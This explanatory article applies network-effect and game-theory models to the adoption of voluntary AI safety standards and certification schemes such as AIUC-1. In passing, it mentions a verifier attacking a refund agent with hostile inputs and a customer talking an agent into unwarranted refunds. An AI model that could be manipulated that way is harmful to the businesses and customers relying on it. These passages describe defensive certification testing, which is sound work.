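# Network effects and tipping points in the adoption of voluntary AI safety standards

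## What voluntary safety standards are and why adoption depends on others

A voluntary safety standard is a published set of safety requirements that no law obliges a company to meet. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence can now choose among many. Adopting one may make a company's own systems safer, but much of the benefit usually depends on how many other companies have adopted it. A certificate can win contracts if customers recognise it, but otherwise it is mostly an expense. A standard can therefore end up in use almost everywhere or almost nowhere without any difference in its text or price. Economists and sociologists explained this pattern decades ago, using cases such as telephones, ice hockey and riots.

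A standard is an agreed way of doing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) separates technical standards, which specify how a product should behave or how to test it, from management standards, which specify how an organisation should run itself, such as who has to approve a release or what happens after a failure. Most standards come from standards bodies, where companies negotiate the text, often with academics and civil society groups. A single firm's design can also become a standard because everyone uses it. Either way, the requirements have to be concrete enough for somebody to check, so a standard could include a fixed format for disclosing test results, but not just a principle such as "AI should be transparent".

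In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside audits of their safety controls but creates no new legal requirement, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

A company can also claim to meet a standard when it doesn't, and outsiders usually can't check. A verification scheme is the set of tests, audits and certificates that lets them find out whether a company or system meets a standard. Examples are AIUC-1, for AI agents (systems that take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text), and ISO/IEC 42001, for how an organisation manages its AI. The standard and the scheme often share a name, but a company can follow the requirements without getting the certificate. It then gets the safety without the proof, and the value of the proof depends on others more than the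 value of the safety does.

### Who does what in a certification

Five roles recur. The right-hand column shows who fills each one in an imagined case where a bank is considering using a vendor's customer-service agent that can issue refunds.

| Role | What the company does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains or builds an AI model or agent | The laboratory that trained the underlying model; the vendor, which built the agent on top of it |
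| Operator | Runs an AI system in service and bears the cost of meeting the standard; often the developer itself | The vendor |
| Integrator | Builds others' AI systems into its products or processes, and can prefer or require certified ones | The bank |
| Verifier | Runs the scheme's technical tests and issues or withdraws its certificates | A certification company |
| Auditor | Independently examines the operator's evidence and reports whether it meets the standard | An audit firm |

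The bank's security team wants to know whether a customer could talk the agent into refunding money it shouldn't. The vendor decides to answer with a certificate. It first defines which agent, tools and data the certificate will cover, then compares its practices with the standard and fixes the gaps. The verifier then attacks the agent with hostile inputs to see whether it leaks data or takes unsafe actions. Finally, the auditor reviews the vendor's policies and technical evidence and reports whether they conform. This sequence follows *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), in which the audit firm Schellman describes a real scheme and puts the usual duration at four to eight weeks.

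The vendor pays for the tests, the audit and its own engineers' time, while the bank pays nothing directly. The vendor also picks the auditor, as it would under AIUC-1, according to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

Knowledge is spread just as unevenly. The verifier learns how the agent behaves under attack. The auditor may see a great deal, since Sensiba, another audit firm, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the vendor receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website and sales material. The bank sees whatever part of this the vendor shows it. It therefore relies on a judgement it neither paid for nor observed, and its own customers rely on that judgement without knowing it exists. The bank still needs to check the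 certificate's scope, which Zeltser warns usually won't cover what the buyer actually uses if it is vaguely worded.

One company may hold several roles. A laboratory that trains a model and serves it to the public is both developer and operator. If the bank ran the agent on its own machines, it would become an operator as well as an integrator. Checking roles can also be combined. For ISO/IEC 42001, an accredited certification body does the audit itself, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains, so the auditor and verifier are the same organisation. The company behind AIUC-1 leaves the audit to other firms but writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to go with them.

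### What a company gains on its own

The vendor would benefit from the standard even if no other company adopted it. The gap assessment might find the refund flaw before a fraudster does, which would spare the vendor the losses, the repair work and perhaps a lawsuit. Mueller and Yoo point out that existing US law on negligence and defective products already applies to carelessly built AI, so a vendor with fewer accidents faces fewer claims, whatever its rivals do. Its engineers also get a list of things to check, which a small firm may not have the expertise to write itself.

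*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) splits a buyer's willingness to pay for a product into two parts, r + v(y). The first part, r, is what the product is worth to that buyer by itself. The second, v(y), is the value added by other users, where y is the number of users the buyer expects the network to have, and it is zero when there are none. In the model, v rises with y at a decreasing rate, and r differs between buyers. For a safety standard, r is the value to a company of avoiding its own accidents. This value must differ a lot between companies, because a vendor whose agent moves money has more to lose than one whose agent drafts newsletters.

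If r alone exceeds the cost of adopting, the company adopts regardless of what others do. This is probably true of requirements that a careful engineering team would meet anyway, but it is clearly not true of others. Mueller and Yoo give the example of standards against algorithmic bias, which cost money to meet and may not increase profits, at least in the short term. Where an accident would mostly hurt people other than the vendor and its customers, the vendor's own saving is also less than the precaution's value to society. In all these cases, some other benefit has to make up the difference between the cost and r, and adoption by others could provide it.

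### Direct and indirect network effects

A network effect occurs when the value of adopting something changes as others adopt it. The telephone is the textbook case of a direct effect, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. Indirect effects work through another group, such as software developers in Katz and Shapiro's example of the personal computer. Owners benefit when more people have the computer because more software is then written for it.

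Safety standards don't work quite like either. A vendor's agent doesn't handle refunds any better because a rival's agent has passed the same tests. But the rival's adoption has a direct effect on what other people expect, because the standard becomes normal practice in the trade as more vendors adopt it. For example, if only two of fifty vendors held a certificate, a buyer would conclude nothing from its absence, but if forty-five held one, the buyer would expect the other five to explain why they didn't. Courts can also encourage adoption. Mueller and Yoo note that compliance with a widely accepted standard may count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a company took reasonable care. A standard becomes widely accepted only if many companies adopt it. Katz and Shapiro mention some related mechanisms in a footnote, including market share as a signal of quality, and then set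 them aside. For a safety certificate, these look like the main way one vendor's adoption affects others.

Rivals' adoption can also lower the value of a vendor's own certificate. The first certified vendor has a selling point that its competitors lack, and it loses that advantage as they certify too. Zeltser lists a similar advantage among the reasons to move early, since a vendor that certifies before its buyers demand it can frame the conversation about security. The net effect of a rival's certificate therefore depends on whether a vendor benefits more from standing out or from not being left out. Standing out probably matters more when few vendors have adopted the standard, and not being left out when many have, but this is a guess about buyers and will vary by market.

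The indirect effect operates between vendors and buyers. If only one vendor holds the certificate, a bank that insists on it has a single supplier and no bargaining power. If a dozen hold it, the bank can require it and still choose among suppliers, so it becomes worthwhile to write the requirement into contracts and teach purchasing staff to read an audit report. Each buyer that asks for the certificate gives the remaining vendors another reason to get it. But when few vendors are certified, buyers don't ask, so vendors see no reason to pay for certification. Zeltser calls demand from buyers the clearest reason for an agent vendor to seek certification. Schellman reports that large buyers increasingly include AI governance requirements in their vendor evaluations, but it gives no figures and, as an audit firm, has an interest in saying so.

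Each adopter also makes a standard easier for others to adopt by adding to the demand for auditors and verifiers. Katz and Shapiro observed that foreign carmakers at first sold less in part because buyers knew that few garages had experience with their cars. Similarly, an audit firm will train staff for a new standard only if it expects enough clients, and until firms do so, audits will stay scarce and probably slow and expensive.

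Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied to the early literature that many so-called network externalities are ordinary network effects that ownership and contracts can deal with. Their argument partly applies here, since the owner of a certification scheme profits from later customers and so has a reason to offer early ones a discount. Vendors could also sign contracts under which each adopts if enough of the others do. But Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, found such contracts promising in theory but little used.

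### Complementary adoption and tipping points

Adoption reinforces itself only if each company's adoption increases the others' gain from adopting, relative to staying out. This is called complementary adoption, and Farrell and Klemperer include it in their definition of a direct network effect. A benefit that adopters and non-adopters share equally isn't enough. If a dozen vendors make their agents safer and the public comes to trust AI agents more as a result, a thirteenth vendor gains even without a certificate, so it has no new reason to get one. With vaccination, the incentive even weakens, because skipping it becomes safer as more people get vaccinated.

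In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the game theorist Thomas Schelling (1973) examined choices whose results depend on what other people choose. His opening example came from a news report about professional ice hockey players who still went without helmets after a player had suffered a severe head injury. One of them called this foolish, but said he did it because the others did and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling drew two curves for such choices, showing how what a person gets from joining and from staying out changes with the number of others who join. When the joining curve starts lower and climbs more steeply, the two cross.

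That picture has two stable equilibria, everybody in and everybody out. An equilibrium is a pattern of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, so people can stay in the worse one indefinitely, each waiting for the rest to move. The crossing between the two is the tipping point, or critical mass, the level of adoption above which more parties join and below which adopters leave. Schelling distinguished cases like this, where the better outcome holds once people reach it or confidently expect it, from cases where everyone would still prefer to defect and only coercion or a binding contract works. Hockey helmets may belong to either group. Many players believed that a helmet made them play worse, and if a player would gain by taking his off even when all the others wore theirs, only a rule could have kept helmets on. A voluntary standard that costs companies more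 than it saves them can last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each company prefers to keep following it once the others do.

Katz and Shapiro applied expectations of this kind to competing firms, whereas earlier economic work on networks had looked at monopolies. If buyers expect one firm's product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it does dominate. When products are incompatible, the model has several equilibria, which differ in which firms win, but it has exactly one when products are fully compatible. It therefore fits a contest between rival standards better than the question of whether a single standard catches on. The critical mass model is a closer guide to that question. Brian Krauth, in *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, finds an early version in Herbert Simon's 1954 work on voters who favour the expected winner, and credits Schelling and the sociologist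 Mark Granovetter with generalising it in the 1970s.

Schelling's 1973 paper treated people as all alike. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) let them differ. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before that person will too, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot stops at one person, even though the crowd is almost identical.

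If the crowd is 100 vendors and rioting is certifying, the example shows why a standard shouldn't be judged by its uptake. A standard with one adopter may need only one more to reach all 100. The example also shows how temporary help can have a lasting effect. If a sponsor in the second crowd pays any one further vendor to certify, there are two adopters, so the vendors with threshold 2 follow, and then all the rest. The sponsor can then stop paying, because the vendor it paid now has 99 certified rivals and its own reasons to stay certified. This is self-sustaining adoption, which persists after subsidies, launch funding and temporary promises end. In another hypothetical case, every vendor except the first has a threshold of 10 or more. A sponsor that paid three vendors would bring the total to four, but nobody else would follow, and the standard would be back to one adopter when the money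 ran out.

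## The adoption game and its good and bad equilibria

In the simplest model, identical companies each either adopt a standard or stay out. A company that stays out gets 0. A company that adopts gets a + bx − c, where x is the share of the other companies that have adopted. Here a is the benefit of adopting alone, which mostly comes from avoiding one's own accidents, b is the further benefit when everyone else has adopted, and c is the cost of adopting.

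A company gains by adopting when a + bx − c is above zero, that is, when x is above (c − a)/b. This share is the tipping point, x*. It falls between 0 and 1 only if c is larger than a but smaller than a + b. At a lower cost, every company would adopt regardless of what the others did, and at a higher cost, none would.

Suppose a = 1, b = 6 and c = 5. If every company adopts, each gets 1 + 6 − 5 = 2. A company that adopts alone gets 1 − 5 = −4. The tipping point is (5 − 1)/6, or two thirds. In a market of 31 vendors, each has 30 rivals, so a vendor gains from certifying only if more than 20 of its rivals are certified. If no vendor has certified yet, at least 22 would have to certify together for any of them to gain.

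Full adoption and no adoption are both stable. If a tenth of the companies try the standard while the rest stay out, they get about −3.4 each and drop it. If a tenth leave a standard that everyone else uses, they lose about 1.4 each and have a reason to come back. At exactly two thirds adoption, adopting and staying out have the same payoff, so no company gains by switching, but any disturbance grows. At 70%, the payoff from adopting is 0.2, so more companies join and the payoff rises further. At 60%, it is −0.4, so adopters leave and the payoff falls further for those who remain.

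Real companies differ in all three quantities, so each has its own threshold, like the people in Granovetter's imagined riot. Treating companies as identical makes the incentives easier to see.

### Why staying out is the less risky choice

Every company in the example prefers universal adoption, but a company that can't tell what the others will do has to weigh losing 4 if it adopts alone against missing a gain of 2 if it stays out while the others adopt. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten formalized this comparison as risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Adopting would then yield 1 + 3 − 5 = −1 on average, so staying out is risk-dominant. Adoption becomes risk-dominant only when the tipping point is below one half, which in this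 example requires a cost below 4.

The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that this rule can determine which equilibrium occurs. Their method, called global games, assumes that players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Suppose that each company has only its own estimate of the cost, with a small error, while a is still 1 and b is still 6. A company whose estimate is below 1 adopts whatever the others do. A company whose estimate is just above 1 can expect about half of the others to have lower estimates and therefore adopt. Its net gain from adopting would then be about 3, so it adopts too. Companies with slightly higher estimates can work this out and also adopt, and the same reasoning then extends to companies with higher estimates still.

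The same reasoning works from the other end. No company adopts if it estimates the cost at above 7, so a company with an estimate just below 7 expects about half of the others to stay out, and stays out as well. The two chains of reasoning meet at 4, where adopting alongside half of the others has zero net benefit. In the only remaining equilibrium, companies adopt if they think the cost is below 4 and stay out if they think it is above. This holds however small the errors in their estimates are. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended the approach to large groups, such as currency traders deciding whether to attack a fixed exchange rate.

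At a cost of 5, or any cost between 4 and 7, the standard would benefit everyone and still fail. For it to succeed, a sponsor would only need to bring the cost just below 4, rather than below 1, where adopting is worthwhile even alone.

The argument assumes that companies rely mainly on private estimates. If they all trust the same precise public information, both equilibria can return. This is one reason to think a joint public announcement could do more than a series of private assurances. The argument also assumes that companies follow a long chain of reasoning about each other. They may not reason that far, although groups in laboratory experiments do often get stuck in the bad equilibrium.

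### Free riding on other companies' safety

In the game so far, a company outside the standard gains nothing when others adopt it. This assumption is plausible if a certificate mainly helps companies win contracts, but outsiders also benefit from any general rise in safety and public trust.

The result changes if the illustrative numbers stay the same but a non-adopter gains 5x from the others' adoption. The 6x an adopter receives can then be read as 5x that goes to everybody and x that goes only to adopters. The incentive to adopt is now (1 + 6x − 5) − 5x, or x − 4. It is −4 when nobody else has adopted and −3 when everybody has, so adopting never pays. Universal adoption would still give each company 2 instead of 0, but any company could then leave and get 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better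 off if none did. Reaching a critical mass can't solve it. Even if a sponsor brought adoption to 90%, each adopter would be 3.1 worse off than if it left.

Adoption is still complementary in this example because the incentive rises with x, but the incentive never rises above zero. More generally, if non-adopters gain dx, the tipping point becomes (c − a)/(b − d). With d = 1, it moves from two thirds to four fifths. Once d reaches 2, joining is not worthwhile at any share of adopters below 100%. A leak of only a third of the network benefit to non-adopters is therefore enough to destroy the good equilibrium, and a safety standard seems likely to reach that threshold easily.

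A temporary subsidy wouldn't solve this game, though it can be enough in a coordination game. The payment would have to exceed 3 per company and be permanent. The alternatives are to penalise non-adopters or find benefits that only adopters can receive.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models a case in between, in which groups of AI researchers decide whether to follow an ethical norm. If enough members follow it, the group is safe. If too few do, everyone risks losing part of what they have. Those who ignore the norm save its cost either way, so a member gains by complying only if its choice takes the group over the threshold and the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost. If the threshold is three out of five laboratories, for example, a fourth has no reason to join once three have complied, so the good outcome is a mixture of compliers and free riders. Depending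 on its parameters, the model produces either a prisoner's dilemma or two stable states, one with no compliance and one with this kind of mixture. Compliance was more likely when the norm cost little, the perceived risk was high and the group was small, since a member of a small group is more likely to make the difference.

Companies can also adopt only the easy part of a standard. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models this choice for doctors, who may use an AI tool to save themselves time without reorganising their clinic around it. The clinic-wide benefits arrive only when enough doctors reorganise. Both full and partial adoption can be stable, and the more a doctor gains from partial use, the higher the tipping point for full adoption. The same could happen if a vendor wrote the policies that a standard requires but skipped the expensive testing. If doing so were worth 1 to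 the vendor in the original example, full adoption would have to be worth more than 1 instead of more than 0, and the tipping point would rise from two thirds to five sixths.

### The AI race model

For companies building the most advanced AI, the main drawback of safety may be lost time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams compete to dominate an area of AI. The race takes a set number of rounds at speed 1, and in each round a team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra and moves at speed 1, while unsafe work avoids that cost and moves at a speed s above 1. The first team to finish takes a large prize, and teams that tie share it. A team that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and working unsafely half the time halves that probability.

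Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying the rival's last move. Teams tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more. Over time this process favours the risk-dominant strategy, so the same test applies as in the adoption game. Conditional safety doesn't change the result when the prize is large and the race is short, because the unsafe rival has a decisive lead by the time the conditional team reacts.

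The model's two boundaries follow from comparing the expected prize per round for safe and unsafe teams, ignoring the small earnings from individual rounds. Two unsafe teams share the prize just as two safe teams do, but finish s times sooner, so they earn s times as much per round if they avoid disaster, which has probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for both when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, again s times sooner and with probability 1 − p. Safety is risk-dominant when 1/2 > 3s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

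If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the teams do best by taking the risk, and they take it. Above 0.78, they do better by working safely, and safe work prevails. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where both teams would be better off safe but the population drifts towards unsafe work.

This zone contains both games discussed above. Cutting corners against a safe rival yields a higher payoff than staying safe when s(1 − p) > 1/2, which for s = 1.5 means p below about 0.67. The table shows the payoffs for an illustrative prize worth 100 per round at safe speed. A safe team facing an unsafe one always gets 0.

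| Disaster probability p | Each team, both safe | Each team, both unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | No dilemma: both prefer the risk |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Coordination, with unsafe work risk-dominant |
| 0.8 | 50 | 15 | 30 | Coordination, with safe work risk-dominant |

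At p = 0.5, a team that trusted its rival to keep a promise to be safe would still earn more by cutting corners, 75 instead of 50. At p = 0.7, it would earn less by cutting corners, so a believable promise from its rival would be enough to make it choose safety too. A policymaker who knew only that the race was in the dilemma zone wouldn't know whether a believable promise would be enough.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With N teams, the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams and s = 1.5, it is 0.94. The lower boundary stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone covers most of the range. A lone corner-cutter among five takes the whole prize instead of a fifth of it, so each team is more tempted to cut corners, and there are more teams that might do so.

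In this model, "collectively preferred" means best for the racers, since only their payoffs are included. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival, and the boundaries for a short race didn't move, but that version still leaves out everyone outside the race. Unsafe work at p = 0.2 might be best for the teams and terrible for everyone else. The model also has no customers who could pay more for a safe product, although getting them to do so is supposed to be the main effect of a certificate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data for estimating s or p. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, the speed advantage stops mattering and the chance of being caught matters a lot. In part of that range the problem reverses, and teams are more careful than is good for their own average payoff.

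### Voluntary commitments in the race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a stage in which two teams can agree to work safely before they race. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a team agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. Some teams commit honestly, some commit in order to cheat, and some don't commit. The honest teams work safely only with a partner that has also committed.

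When punishment hurt the team imposing it, commitments led to much less unsafe work in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. Punishing all unsafe work also suppressed risk-taking at low values of p, where taking risks left the teams better off. Commitments avoided this problem because teams that wanted to take risks there could decline to commit.

This is encouraging for voluntary standards, but the result depends heavily on the penalties. In the main runs, s is 1.5 and a penalty takes 1 off a cheat's speed, leaving it at half the speed of a safe team. It is hard to think of a private certification body that could slow a leading AI developer that much. When punishing also set the punisher back heavily, some cheats survived. Teams join voluntarily but are punished for breaking their promise, and Han and colleagues themselves say such commitments are closer to enforced regulation than to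 ordinary soft law.

### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. These labels are reasonable starting points, but in the race model, changing one number can turn one game into the other.

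Much of the recent argument concerns states racing to build AI that surpasses humans. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does, then disputes it, arguing that racing increases several risks and makes the rival more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium. If superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, winning the race could be worse than mutual restraint, because a state close to building such AI might provoke a pre-emptive attack, lose control of the system, or see a small group at home seize power.

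The outcome depends mainly on how much a party gains by going ahead alone while the others hold back. Ordinary safety standards probably fare worse here than restraint on superintelligence does, because a vendor that skips the tests on its refund agent risks only some money and embarrassment. If most of the harm falls on other people, fear of an accident won't make the vendor comply.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate g. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means holding back to the speed of safety research. Of these two patterns, only racing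 is an equilibrium if the effective disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing is if the rate is above (1 − g)α. Between the two values, both are equilibria.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer that both pace, but a leader that paces while its rival races earns 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races too. This difference of only about 1.5% is enough to sustain the bad equilibrium. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and so favours pacing.

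In the basic version of this model, pacing is an equilibrium whenever the firms would both earn more by pacing than by racing, because each firm sees at once what the other does and can respond. The firms therefore do not face a prisoner's dilemma. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of risk, pacing remains an equilibrium only when the delay is short enough.

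Suppose the prisoner's dilemma with 5x above recurs every year with the same payoffs, and all companies drop the standard once they discover a defector. A defector caught after one year gets 5 once and then nothing, while a company that complies gets 2 every year. Complying works out at least as well as defecting if a company values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. If discovery takes two years, the threshold rises to about 77%. Repetition and good monitoring can thus turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, although the threat to abandon the standard because of one defector becomes less believable as the group grows.

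Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reaches a similar condition from a different game, in which two firms choose when to release a model that gets better and safer with time. The first to release wins most of the market, so each wants to release just before the other, and both release earlier than a monopolist would. Promises to wait can hold if they are public and the firms can detect breaches. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a pledge to pause as an example of the pressure to release early.

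People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play a version of the race with s = 1.5. Each race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received a bonus of 100 points. They set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and a setback could affect only a winner or a player who tied. They analysed data from 338 participants.

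If the boundaries of the original model carried over, these risks would fall into three different regions. But participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time at 10% risk and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The planned comparison between the two higher risks found no difference. Participants' general taste for risk didn't predict their choices, but the odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled when the rival's last move had been unsafe. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating, but it fits a game in which people match each other. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, since the estimate was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

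In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to groups of three to five. The models' strategies differed widely, and unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with group size. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are weak evidence of what companies would do.

### How to tell the two games apart

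Either a coordination problem or free riding can cause low uptake. The two differ in whether a company would keep following the standard if it were certain that all the others would. Nobody can observe that directly, but there are several indirect signs.

Whether adoption is a coordination game or a free-rider problem depends partly on who receives the benefits. If buyers turn away uncertified vendors, or insurers charge them more, staying out costs a company more as adoption spreads, and adoption is plausibly a coordination game. If the main benefits are public trust and fewer accidents across the industry, free riding is more likely. Observers can check this by comparing the contracts and insurance premiums of certified and uncertified companies.

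The best evidence of whether companies face a coordination problem or a free-riding problem probably comes from what happens when temporary support ends. If a sponsor stops paying and nearly everyone stays, adoption had passed a tipping point. If companies leave even though almost all their rivals are still in, the problem is free riding. Departures when adoption is low are weak evidence, since companies would leave in either game.

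What companies ask for is also evidence of which problem they face, though it is less reliable. Companies facing a coordination problem should want a common text, a starting date and assurance that rivals will join, while those facing a free-riding problem should want inspections and penalties for the others. But a company that doesn't intend to adopt can also say, at no risk, that it will move when its rivals do. A signed contract to adopt once a set number of others have adopted is much stronger evidence.

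A cluster of adoptions doesn't by itself show that vendors influence one another. Vendors may certify in the same month because each is responding to the others, or because one large customer told them all to. To distinguish these explanations, an observer would need to find a case where some vendors adopted for a reason that didn't affect the rest, then check whether the rest followed.

Secrecy is a different kind of warning sign, because a vendor may want the certificate once its rivals have it and still prefer to get it without doing the work. Obtaining the certificate is a coordination game, but meeting the standard is a prisoner's dilemma, so safety could be low even when many vendors are certified. The gap between certification and compliance depends on how well the verifier and auditor can detect vendors that haven't met the standard.

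## How the value of a verification scheme depends on participants and quality

A certificate is useful to a buyer only if safe systems are more likely to get one than unsafe systems. That difference largely determines the scheme's quality, q, which is the share of a perfect check's value that the scheme delivers. The share of vendors that apply for certification, x, affects how often a buyer can find a certified supplier and what the buyer can conclude about an uncertified one. The scheme's value to a buyer is therefore a function of both, V(x, q).

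### What a buyer learns from a certificate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the refund agents on offer are unsafe, and that an unsafe one costs a bank $450,000 more in expected losses than a safe one. A bank that can't tell them apart expects to lose an extra 40% of $450,000, or $180,000. A perfect check would prevent that loss, so it is worth $180,000 to the bank.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose that 100 vendors apply, 60 with safe agents and 40 with unsafe ones, and that the verifier passes 95% of the safe agents and 10% of the unsafe ones. It then certifies 57 safe agents and 4 unsafe ones, so 6.6% of certified agents are unsafe. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. If u is the share of unsafe systems on the market, s the share of safe systems that pass and f the share of unsafe systems that pass, then the chance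 that a certified system is unsafe is uf / (uf + (1 − u)s).

Choosing a certified agent cuts the bank's risk from 40% to 6.6%, which is worth about 150,000 dollars. Dividing this by 180,000 gives a q of about 0.84. The table shows what happens if the verifier still passes 95% of safe agents but passes more or fewer unsafe ones.

| Unsafe agents that pass | Certified agents that are unsafe | Value of a certificate (dollars) | q |
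|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 180,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 150,000 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 15% | 113,000 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 26% | 63,000 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, unsafe agents pass as often as safe ones, so the bank learns nothing, however much work went into the audit.

Failing safe agents lowers q less than passing unsafe ones does. If the verifier passed only 70% of safe agents and still passed 10% of unsafe ones, q would be 0.78. Most of the harm would fall on vendors whose safe agents were denied a certificate. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models the certification of AI agents from an imperfect measure of their risk, proposes monitoring, liability and suspension for unsafe agents that pass, and appeals and retesting for safe agents that fail. A verifier can pass fewer unsafe agents by requiring scores well inside the limit, but it will then fail more safe ones.

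People seem able to use imperfect signals. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could delegate decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of them secretly poor. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score but not a second score for the quality of its data, and this partial information improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems. Other participants saw both scores and avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. The participants were not professional buyers, but the result suggests that V is closer to an upper limit than to what buyers will gain.

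### Availability, vetting and the value function

Suppose the bank has one vendor in mind and four others would suit it equally well. The scheme lowers the bank's risk only if at least one of those four is certified, since otherwise the bank buys from its original choice. If vendors apply at random and 61% of applicants pass, the chance that at least one of the four is certified is m(x) = 1 − (1 − 0.61x)⁴, where x is the share of vendors that apply. This is 22% when a tenth of vendors apply, 77% when half do and 98% when all do.

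A certificate can also save a buyer some of its own vetting. If the bank normally spends 20,000 dollars on questionnaires and calls that do nothing to reduce its risk, a perfect certificate would make them unnecessary and would be worth 200,000 dollars in total. With an imperfect certificate the bank could skip only part of this work. If that part is also roughly q, which is a simplification, the value function is

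V(x, q) = m(x) · q · B

where B is what a perfect check is worth to the buyer, including both the losses it avoids and the vetting it saves.

Buyers with effective vetting of their own gain less from a certificate. If the bank's security team could find as much as the scheme does for 60,000 dollars, the certificate would be worth 60,000 dollars to the bank instead of 150,000. But few buyers can match a good audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It also notes that independent auditors in other industries review such material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Certificates are therefore worth most to buyers that can't check for themselves, and these buyers are also the least likely to notice that a scheme is bad.

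Participation and quality multiply because a buyer needs both a certified vendor to choose and a certificate that gives reliable information about safety. Since m(x) can't exceed 1, V can't exceed qB, however many vendors join. Ignoring the saving on vetting, the lax scheme, which passes 50% of unsafe agents, is worth about 63,000 dollars to the bank when every vendor applies. The strict scheme, which passes 10%, is worth that much when only about a fifth of vendors apply, and 147,000 dollars when all do. A sponsor that recruited more vendors by weakening the tests could easily leave buyers worse off.

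### When silence becomes informative

Buyers can also learn from the absence of a certificate, and they learn more when more vendors participate. If a random tenth of 1,000 vendors apply to the strict scheme, 396 of the 939 uncertified vendors are unsafe. That is 42%, barely more than the 40% in the market as a whole. If all 1,000 apply and the test stays the same, 360 of the 390 uncertified vendors are unsafe, or 92%.

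| Share of vendors that apply | Uncertified agents that are unsafe | Extra a buyer would pay for a certified agent (dollars) | V for the buyer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 160,000 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 55% | 217,000 | 115,000 |
| 90% | 81% | 334,000 | 144,000 |
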